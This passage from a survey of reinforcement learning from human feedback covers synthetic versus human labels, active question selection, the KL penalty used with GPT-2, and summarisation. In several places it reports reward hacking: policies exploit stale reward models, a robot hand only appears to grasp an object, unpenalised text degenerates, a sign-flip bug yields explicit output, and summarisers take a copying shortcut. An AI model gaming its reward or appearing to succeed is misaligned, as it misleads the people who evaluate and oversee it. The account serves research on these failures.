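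Among the Atari games, human answers did better than synthetic labels only in BeamRider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about equally well in the others where people gave the answers. Labelers' attempts to shape the reward probably explain the better result in BeamRider. Shaping also helped on Ant and in Enduro with A3C, but did harm in those three games where human answers did worse. On Ant, the labelers followed a strict order of priorities worked out beforehand, which may be why shaping helped there.

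### Later comparisons of people and programs

Synthetic labels are so convenient that many researchers kept using them in place of people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, objected that the existing benchmarks all relied on programs with perfect knowledge of the reward. They noted that an earlier study with a small number of expert answers had found that people and programs often disagreed. They collected crowdsourced feedback for 30 tasks and found that policies trained on it were competitive with those trained on carefully designed rewards. They filtered the answers twice to remove careless ones, so the result applies to crowdsourcing with quality control.

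In *MENTOR* (2024), human and program-generated labels disagreed 10 to 20% of the time on tasks such as pushing an object with a robot arm, but policies learned at comparable rates from either. The researchers concluded that they could use programs in place of people in their other experiments.

The most recent of these comparisons is in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with answers for about ten pairs of clips per task. A neural network trained on videos of human activity measures how closely other clips resemble the ones already judged, and the method uses that to guess the answers for thousands more pairs. Across seven sets of robot data, the average score was 78.6 with labels from a program and 75.5 with labels from people. Most of the gap came from the two datasets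 for Walker, a two-legged robot, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

These results agree fairly well with the 2017 results. In simulated robotics, where the goal is obvious, people's answers are usually a little worse than a program's and occasionally better. The large failures occurred in Atari games, where a labeler could reasonably have ideas about strategy.

### What the known score could measure

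A policy trained on human answers can play badly for at least four reasons. The reward model may fit the answers poorly, the policy may fail to maximise the learned reward, labelers may press the wrong key, or they may want something different from what the game rewards. Ibarz and colleagues could separate these causes because they knew the true score. Using synthetic labels rules out the last two, and adding deliberate errors to those labels shows how much wrong key presses matter. They also plotted the learned reward against the true one. For most games, the reward learned from synthetic labels aligned reasonably well with the true reward, so a poor fit was not the general explanation for low scores. They could also tell when a policy was exploiting a reward model that no longer received new answers, because the predicted reward rose while the real score fell.

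A low score doesn't always mean that the method failed to learn what the labeler wanted. The labeler who disliked deaths in Montezuma's Revenge got a policy that avoided them, which was arguably a partial success at learning that person's preferences, even though it failed by the game's standard. Because success in these experiments is measured by the score, every difference between the labeler and the game's programmer counts as an error by the labeler.

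The heavy use of synthetic labels also limits the evidence. A NIPS reviewer in 2018 worried that these labels might just be helping the policy reconstruct the game's own reward, in which case it should be compared with a policy that could see that reward. The last column of the table shows this comparison, and the policy trained on the learned reward usually does worse. Ibarz and colleagues replied that the comparison wasn't like for like, because their labels covered less than 1% of the policy's experience. That is a fair defence of how few labels the method needs, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's other question, which was whether people are bad at giving this kind of feedback.

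The tasks also gave a policy little opportunity to look successful when it wasn't. Christiano and colleagues had removed the parts of the robots' rewards that a viewer couldn't see, and in Enduro a labeler can see everything that matters when a car overtakes another. The robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object came from a different kind of task, in which the video could look right even though the goal had not been met.

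## Which questions to ask, and in what form

Because a program could answer in a labeler's place, Christiano and colleagues could also change the kind of question and measure the effect on the score. In one test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of choosing between two clips, and the reward model learned to predict those totals by minimising the squared error.

In the simulated robotics tasks, choices between two clips worked much better than exact totals, even though the totals show both which clip is better and by how much. The researchers thought this was because the size of the rewards varies so much in those tasks. If a reward model predicts 900 for a clip worth 1,000, the squared error is 10,000, while predicting 5 for a clip worth 10 gives an error of only 25. Training therefore concentrates on the largest totals. A choice records only which clip is better,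 so it is the same whether the totals are large or small.

In Atari, the researchers had already limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the reward model mainly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and choices gave quite different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better. Limiting rewards this way wouldn't have suited the robots, where the relative size of rewards matters.

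The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people's scores, unlike the program's, are not perfectly consistent. They found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, especially in the robotics tasks and for new behaviours such as the backflip.

### Why ratings from 1 to 10 failed

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers rate each text from 1 to 10 before settling on choices. In the best case, a rating gives the reward model more information than a choice, but several things went wrong.

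Two good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert their ratings to a common scale, and the relation between the two sets of ratings was noisy. It was also hard to tell who was working carefully. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, mixed in test questions on which trusted labelers had agreed, and removed people who did badly on them. But if most texts deserve a 7 or an 8, someone who always answers 7 without reading will look fairly accurate. When the task is to choose between four texts, someone who chooses without reading will be right only a quarter of the time.

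The ratings also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the new texts as the policy changed. For example, they might give a 7 to a typical early summary and also to a typical later one, even though the later one is better. The reward model would then learn that the two are equally good.

Choices avoid this problem because labelers don't have to remember what a 7 means. But if every question compares texts from the same stage of training, the answers don't directly show whether later texts are better than earlier ones. To measure progress, the researchers regularly showed labelers two texts from the original language model alongside two from the current policy, and they added the labelers' answers to the training data.

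### Longer clips and more options

A labeler can compare two short clips almost as fast as two still moments. When Christiano and colleagues cut the simulated robots' clips from 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) to a single step, the policies did much worse with the same 700 synthetic labels. Single steps would have required many more comparisons to get equally good results. They didn't run this test on Atari games, where the reward model needed several frames at once.

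Longer clips generally made each answer more useful but each frame less useful, because one answer covered more steps and the reward model had to infer which ones mattered. The researchers chose the clip length by looking at how long labelers took to answer. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. This is a sensible way to save labelers' time, but it doesn't ensure that a clip is long enough to show what matters, which may have been the problem in Qbert.

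For text, Ziegler and colleagues offered four options so that labelers could give more information each time they read the shared material. In their summarisation task, a labeler read up to 500 tokens of a post or article and up to 75 tokens of each summary, which comes to at most 650 tokens with two summaries and 800 with four. For 23% more reading, the labeler picks one of four answers instead of one of two, which can give up to two bits of information instead of one. The book passages were much shorter, so going from two options to four adds about 50% more reading, and the benefit is smaller.

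### Asking where the reward models disagree

A policy produces far more clips than anyone can watch, so a program has to pick the pairs. In most of the 2017 experiments, it worked as follows:

1. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it planned to show.
2. For each pair, three reward networks, trained on different samples of the answers, each predicted which clip the labeler would prefer.
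3. The program calculated the variance of the three predictions.
4. The labeler saw the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

Suppose the three networks give the first clip in one pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, while in another pair all three give the first clip a 50% chance. The average is 50% both times, but only the first pair is worth asking about. The networks' predictions for that pair differ, so a new answer will be evidence against at least one of them. For the second pair the predictions already match, so one more answer will probably change them little. Researchers call the uncertainty about the first pair *epistemic*, meaning that more data could reduce it, and the uncertainty about the second *aleatoric*, meaning that the answers themselves are random.

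Christiano and colleagues called their method for choosing pairs a "crude approximation", and in some tasks it produced a worse policy than picking pairs at random. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say it helped in around three quarters of the tasks. Those tests used synthetic labels, so the failures can't have come from people finding the clips confusing. The networks may have disagreed most about unusual situations that had little effect on the score, but nobody tested this.

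When Ibarz and colleagues extended the method in 2018, they found that this kind of selection did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they picked clips at random.

### Informative questions that people can answer

A question that is informative in theory is useless if the person can't answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. It considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To halve the possibilities, it asks whether you prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but you can't tell the difference.

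Some robots have chosen their questions with a popular method called volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most possible reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by this measure, asking the person to compare a movement with itself is an optimal question. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question before reaching that one.

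They proposed choosing the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ the answer, $\omega$ a description of what the person wants, and $H$ entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be. If the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, both terms are close to one bit, so the gain is almost zero. If it asks about 2 and 8 instead, the robot's uncertainty is still one bit, but a person who is 95% sure of their choice has an uncertainty of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

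The same formula gives 0.35 bits for the pair on which the three networks predicted 90%, 50% and 10%, and zero for the pair on which they all predicted 50%. Disagreement between networks is therefore a rough measure of information gain. The robots in the 2019 study estimated their uncertainty much more accurately, because they only had to learn how much weight a person gave to a few chosen features. The 2017 system had to represent all its uncertainty about an Atari game with three networks.

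Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain method against volume removal with people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket (15 participants), and on a real robot arm (12 participants). Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method each question came from. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those answers. This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal, but there is weaker evidence that it works better than choosing questions at random. The researchers compared those two only on how often simulated users gave wrong answers, and information gain led to slightly fewer.

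In their method, the robot also stops asking once no question is expected to teach it enough to justify the burden, such as the time the person spends answering. It doesn't have to plan several questions ahead, because earlier answers are never expected to make a later answer more informative.

### Selection for language models

For language models, actively selecting questions still doesn't reliably beat choosing them at random. Reported reductions in the number of questions needed range from none to more than tenfold, and they depend heavily on which texts the system can choose from and what the researchers compare it with.

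Choosing questions well could save a lot of time. Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They tested selection on a dataset, collected by other researchers, of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their program was given the answers to 4,096 comparisons. To choose each one, it drew 16 pairs at random and picked the one rated most informative. They tried picking the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%, picking the pair the reward models disagreed about most, and following one randomly chosen reward model each time. None of these rules clearly improved on random choice.

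They then checked whether the reward models disagreed more when their predictions were less accurate. To measure error, they trained a reward model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. The correlation between disagreement and error was never higher than 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. They suspected that the reward models were too similar because all of them began as copies of the same language model. Starting from a pretrained language model makes it possible to learn from so few answers, but it may also make the copies too similar for their disagreement to indicate errors.

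In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the predictions different with fairly little computation. They attached 100 pairs of small networks to one large reward model. In each pair, one network learns from the answers while the other keeps its random starting values, and the pair's prediction is the sum of their outputs. The fixed random networks keep the predictions different until there are enough answers to make them agree. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the system picks the two on which the 100 predictions vary most for the next question. This is essentially the 2017 rule with many more networks.

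One prompt was a request to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 answers, the new system matched an ordinary one trained on 200,000. However, the ordinary system asked all its questions about the original language model's responses, while the new one updated its reward model and policy after every 64 answers. A version that updated just as often but picked pairs at random also beat the ordinary system, so choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving at a million answers, but only by extending the curves far beyond the data. The answers came from a reward model, not people, and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which people's answers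 don't. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier studies at two to five times.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a pair informative. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about near-ties, because their goal is a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair. Once the model can confidently predict which response is better, another answer would be wasted, even if the size of the difference is still uncertain. They report that their methods need fewer labels than existing ones. But near-ties take many answers to settle. In their analysis, the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in reward, so halving the gap takes about four times as many answers.

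Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that the opposite rule, choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, works better for fine-tuning. They gathered responses from 30 language models and fine-tuned on the chosen pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to the recorded choices without a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on the same data and tested it on its own. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for each selection method.

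| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, with random sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap, optimistic estimate | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
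| Large model's response assumed better than small model's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With the large-gap rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the full set collected without active selection. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and its small advantage for reward models was within the noise.

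The last row of the table weakens the case for active selection. For that method, the researchers collected no judgments and assumed that a large model's response was better than a small one's, yet the fine-tuned model got the highest score. Much of the benefit for fine-tuning therefore seems to come from showing the model a clear contrast between responses, whether or not anyone has compared them. But most of the method's lead came from a single benchmark. It also did much worse with two other training algorithms, and its reward model was by far the weakest.

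Large gaps didn't help when all the responses came from one model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that favoured prompts on which the policy was uncertain and pairs with a large predicted gap. The rule had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round of questions and training took about 20 times as long. The policy's own responses probably differ less than responses from 30 models, so there may be little to gain from choosing among them. The rule did help with one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs but kept it when the rule chose the pairs. All the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might behave differently.

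If a policy's responses are too similar, another option is to make them more varied. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus that encourages the policy to explore where past preference data leave the most uncertainty, and reports better results than strong baselines.

Asghari, Melikidze and Oh used language models or reward models to answer the questions in their experiments. With human labelers, pairs with large gaps might help more, because they are easier to judge, and near-ties might help less. Gleave and Irving ran the only experiment here that compared selection rules with random choice on real human answers to pairs of summaries, and they found no clear difference.

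### Answers that contain more than a choice

More informative answers could also reduce the number of questions needed. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. If one summary is inaccurate and another leaves out the main point, two careful people may disagree about which is worse, but each will probably accept that the other has found a real problem. Such answers would also make careless labelers easier to spot. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work in which people told a dialogue system what it should have said, and their replies became ordinary training examples. A correction of this kind is a demonstration, so the labeler must be able to write a better answer.

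Even the tie option that labelers had in 2017 can help. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, adding an "about equal" answer reduced wrong answers and helped robots learn faster. Their formula for the chance of each answer includes the smallest difference a person can notice. With their setting, a person facing two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If the options differ by 3 units of reward, the chance of "about equal" falls to 10%.

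Rubrics break a judgement into separate criteria. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, a language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average won. Ratings are probably safer from a model than from human labelers, because the model judges each response separately and its scale doesn't shift as responses improve during training. But averaging hides differences between the criteria. A response that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5 for helpfulness counts the same as one that scores 4 and 3, if their other ratings match. The system then records only which response won, so the reward model can't learn from the separate ratings.

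Asghari and colleagues propose that when responses become too complex for people to compare, an AI system could explain why one is better and a person could check the explanation. This would apply the idea behind debate to the choice of questions, but they haven't tested the proposal.

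## Moving the method to language models

In the Atari experiments, the policy and the reward model both started with random weights, so a bad reward could do little harm beyond leaving the policy playing badly. GPT-2, the language model that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019, could write fairly good English before any labeler answered a question. Training could change its style but could also destroy its ability to write.

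Ziegler and colleagues kept much of the method but started both the policy and the reward model from a pretrained language model. They gave the policy a single reward for each passage and penalised it for drifting from the model it started as.

### Starting from GPT-2

GPT-2 had been trained to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages. For the story-continuation tasks, the researchers first trained it further on a collection of books. They also lowered its *temperature* to 0.7, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely and the text less erratic. This gave them the starting model, $\rho$. The policy, $\pi$, began as an exact copy of it.

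The reward model took the book excerpt and the whole continuation as input, and the program kept only its output at the last token. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn which token choices tended to raise the score from 2 million passages, each with a single score. The researchers set the discount $\gamma$ to 1, so early tokens got as much credit for the final score as late ones.

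The program cut each continuation at a period between the 16th and 24th tokens so that labelers would see text that looked finished. During training, a continuation without a period in that range got a fixed score of −1, a moderate penalty one standard deviation below the starting model's average. The researchers admitted that cutting at a period was a crude way to find the end of a sentence.

### Earlier work on melodies, chatbots and summaries

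The penalty came from work on generating music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody, but whose tunes wandered and had no theme. They wrote some rules of music theory as a reward and trained a copy of the network on that reward, penalising the copy for departing from the original, which they kept frozen. They reasoned that nobody can fully trust a hand-written reward, so the frozen network should supply whatever the rules leave out. Listeners found the new tunes significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

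Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same penalty to chatbots. Their rewards came from how people reacted in conversation, such as whether they sounded pleased and how long they kept chatting. The researchers thought that asking people to press a button for good replies wouldn't scale. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two papers but asked people for explicit feedback.

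Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) also learned a reward for text from people's judgements. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, they used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. They first compared these ratings with ROUGE, the measure that counts shared word sequences. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE identified as good were not good according to the ratings. The researchers then trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train summarisers, whose summaries people rated above those of the best existing systems. Training the reward model to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating generally worked better than training it to predict the ratings themselves. Ziegler and colleagues, who described this as concurrent work, used a much larger language model, collected new answers, and covered tasks besides summarisation.

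### The penalised reward

If the reward model gives a continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ the score $r(x, y)$, the policy is trained on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the continuation's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. If training has made the continuation ten times more likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.5 the deduction is 1.15. If training has made it less likely, the deduction becomes a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

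Since the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a program can apply the penalty token by token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives an example in which the excerpt is "usually" and the continuation is ", he would". After an update, the log probabilities of the three tokens have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, a total of about 0.26. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the penalty is about 0.04, which lowers a score of 0.4 to 0.36. The written example leaves out the minus sign and so adds the 0.04, but the error is probably only in the text, because the accompanying code reproduced OpenAI's learning curves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that the usual arrangement in 2026 is to give the score at the end and spread the penalty over the tokens, as here.

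To find the best policy under this reward, drop $x$ from the notation and write the average penalised reward as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

As a candidate, take the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used to estimate the best attainable score, in which a factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ multiplies each starting probability:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

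Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If you put this into the first equation, $\rho$ cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof and describes the result as standard.

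Suppose there are only two possible continuations. The starting model writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor for A is $e^0 = 1$ and the factor for B is $e^2 = 7.39$, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

| Policy | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
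|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best policy | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

The best policy still writes the worse continuation more than half the time, because the starting model gave it such a high probability. Under this policy, A and B have the same penalised reward, 0.25, so shifting probability from one to the other can't raise the average. The chance of B would rise only to 15% with $\beta$ at 2, but to above 99.9% with $\beta$ at 0.1.

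In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an update of beliefs. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the evidence counts. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring passage, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. That might be what you want for a summary, but for a story you would want more than one possible continuation.

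### What the text became without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy without the penalty, using the score of their Amazon review classifier as the reward. The excerpts included a love story and a plane crash, but in all the printed samples the policy continued them with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its continuations scored an average of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive according to the classifier.

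The researchers also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. The policy scored just as well and its continuations varied a little more, but they were still gibberish, and most contained phrases like "Love this ride instantly".

The 2019 chatbot paper by Jaques and colleagues helps explain why variety wasn't enough. The penalty has two parts, $+\beta \log \rho$ and $-\beta \log \pi$. The first keeps the text realistic by rewarding text to which the starting model assigns high probability. The second works like an entropy bonus and keeps the text varied. The experiment with the bonus kept only the second part, so the policy could earn the bonus by producing varied nonsense.

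Ziegler and colleagues gave two other reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's writing close to text on which the reward model's predictions are valid. It also helped define the task, because they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

### A classifier in place of people

Before paying people to judge style, the researchers tested the method by using the classifier to simulate a labeler's choices. They needed between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated choices to train a policy that scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. For these tests, they used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million weights, held the KL divergence near 8 nats, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

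Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the reward model than with the classifier itself. Each passage gets only one reward, at the end, so the cause can't be better shaping, which Christiano and colleagues suggested as the reason for a similar effect in simulated robots. The learned score may have been smoother and easier to optimize, but nobody tested this.

After 2 million passages, the policies still scored significantly below the best attainable score, though further training mostly closed the gap. The policies trained on human answers also stopped at 2 million passages, so they probably fell short of the best score attainable under their reward models too.

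### Happy and vivid continuations

The researchers then gave human labelers two tasks. In one, they chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator. In the other, they chose the most "vividly descriptive", counting only physical details. The labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had answered.

Policies trained with the same $\beta$ sometimes drifted by very different amounts, which made them hard to compare. The researchers therefore set a target for the drift and had a program adjust $\beta$, by at most 2% at a time, to keep the policy near it. The target was 10 nats on the happy task and 6 on the vivid one. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model, which averages to about 1.5 times per token over 24 tokens.

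The drift can exceed its target. When Hugging Face reproduced the two tasks, the updates were more aggressive because two software libraries implement the same training algorithm slightly differently. In one run with a larger GPT-2, the drift reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. After the team corrected for this difference, the learning curves closely matched those from OpenAI's code, although part of the original data had been lost and the team had to use substitutes.

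To evaluate the policies, Ziegler and colleagues had three labelers judge each of 1,024 new excerpts. The table gives the share of excerpts on which most of the labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human answers.

| Compared with | Happy | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the classifier | 77% | – |
| Policy trained on 20,000 answers | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 answers collected during training | 50% | 48% |

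These percentages have no error bars because the researchers had no estimate of the largest source of chance variation, the differences between training runs. The labelers also came from the same pool as those who supplied the training answers, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges. But the change in style is easy to see in the printed samples. In one excerpt, three worried people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model has one of them ask, "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" In all the tuned model's versions, the constable smiles, and in one he waves them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

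The samples also suggest why labelers disliked the policy trained on the classifier. It sometimes wrote as though it were reviewing a product. A passage about a local politician ended with "I love that story. You should read it again." A classifier trained on Amazon reviews would probably score that as very positive, but it is strange in a novel. This explanation for the 77% is plausible, but it is a guess based on only a few samples.

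### Why 5,000 answers were enough

Two labelers asked to pick the happiest of four continuations chose the same one only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Yet 5,000 of these answers worked about as well as 20,000, and results got worse only below 5,000. With 2,500 answers, results were still good on the happy task but bad on the vivid task. The researchers attributed the bad result to chance in the training.

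Ziegler and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had already learned most of what the task required. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If the reward model starts from a network that already distinguishes cheerful writing from gloomy writing, it only has to learn from people's answers which kind they prefer.

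The penalty must have helped too. The labelers never had to teach grammar or how to stay on topic, because a policy that wrote ungrammatical or off-topic text would have moved too far from the starting model. The policy only had to learn a fairly simple preference among sentences that GPT-2 might have written anyway.

The simulated labeler needed at least four times as many answers as people did, even though it never made a mistake. This may be because the two experiments used different tests. The simulated experiment measured how close a policy came to the highest score it could get from one particular classifier, quirks included. The human experiment measured only whether people could tell which text was happier, and a policy can pass that test by learning roughly what makes text happy. The models also differed in size, which may have contributed. The researchers ran no experiment to separate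 these explanations, such as training a reward model that hadn't been pretrained on text. Summarisation, a harder task, took 60,000 answers.

### The sign-flip bug

One night, while the researchers were asleep, a mistake in reorganised code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was learning to write whatever labelers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, presumably because the reversal also turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus. But the same mistake separately reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still worked as intended.

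The instructions for the happy task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers, who described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", discovered this only when training had finished.

The formula for the best policy shows why the penalty didn't prevent this. With the sign of the reward reversed, the policy approaches $\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$, which favours low-scoring text as strongly as the correct formula favours high-scoring text. Suppose the starting model writes something explicit once in a thousand times, the reward model scores explicit text at −4 and everything else at 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The probability of explicit text is then multiplied by $e^8$, or about 3,000, before normalization, and its share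 of the output rises from 0.1% to 75%. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the starting model could have written, which included explicit text because GPT-2 had learned from the web.

The penalty made this failure worse in one respect, since fluent obscenity can do more harm than a string of repeated adverbs. The reward model had apparently learned what people objected to accurately enough for the policy to find it. The labelers were best placed to notice the problem but had no way to halt the training, so Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeler something like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

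### Later evidence on the penalty

Researchers still disagree about how much the penalty achieves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true quality, compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a certain distance. If so, the penalty's main benefit is to limit how far the policy drifts, which stopping early can also do.

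The way a program applies the penalty also affects training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of applying it while training language models on mathematics problems. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, was the only one that pushed the model in the right direction on average, and training with it was stable. With two of the others, training became unstable or collapsed.

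There is less reason for the penalty when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025) drops it when training models to reason at length, because they have to move far from where they started. It also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, so the policy has no learned score to exploit. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that developers of reasoning models often left the penalty out before those models began using tools, while people training models on human feedback kept it.

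Leaving out the penalty can still make a model worse at other tasks. In the experiments reported in *APO* (2025), a model that works with images and text scored higher on a test of mathematical reasoning without the penalty at most stages of training, but consistently lower on general benchmarks, because it had lost some of what it had learned before.

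## Summarization, where people's answers were the only measure

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They prompted it for a summary by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. This is short for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users often write before a summary of their posts. The main models learned from 60,000 answers.

Three labelers compared the summaries of each of 1,024 new texts. A majority preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, and the researchers found these high rates worrying.

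### Smart copiers

The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. For an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, it copied one sentence saying that the weather had grounded the plane and another about how long the stop had lasted. The human-written summary also said the flight was meant to demonstrate renewable energy.

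The researchers tried an even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of each text. Labelers preferred these sentences to the policy's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

The policy copied selectively. Its news summaries repeated the first three words of the article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when those words included a colon, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". On Reddit, the share fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". However, the untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the reward model may have learned only to reward copying.

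To check accuracy, the researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. They counted a summary as accurate only if the source text supported everything in it. The table shows these counts beside OpenAI's figures for copying.

| Summaries written by | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
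| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-2 trained on human answers | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human answers | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into something false, so a reader who wanted only true statements would have been right to prefer a model that copied.

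### Truthfulness or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize summaries for information that wasn't in the text, but none against copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before fine-tuning, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them and the policy learned to copy more.

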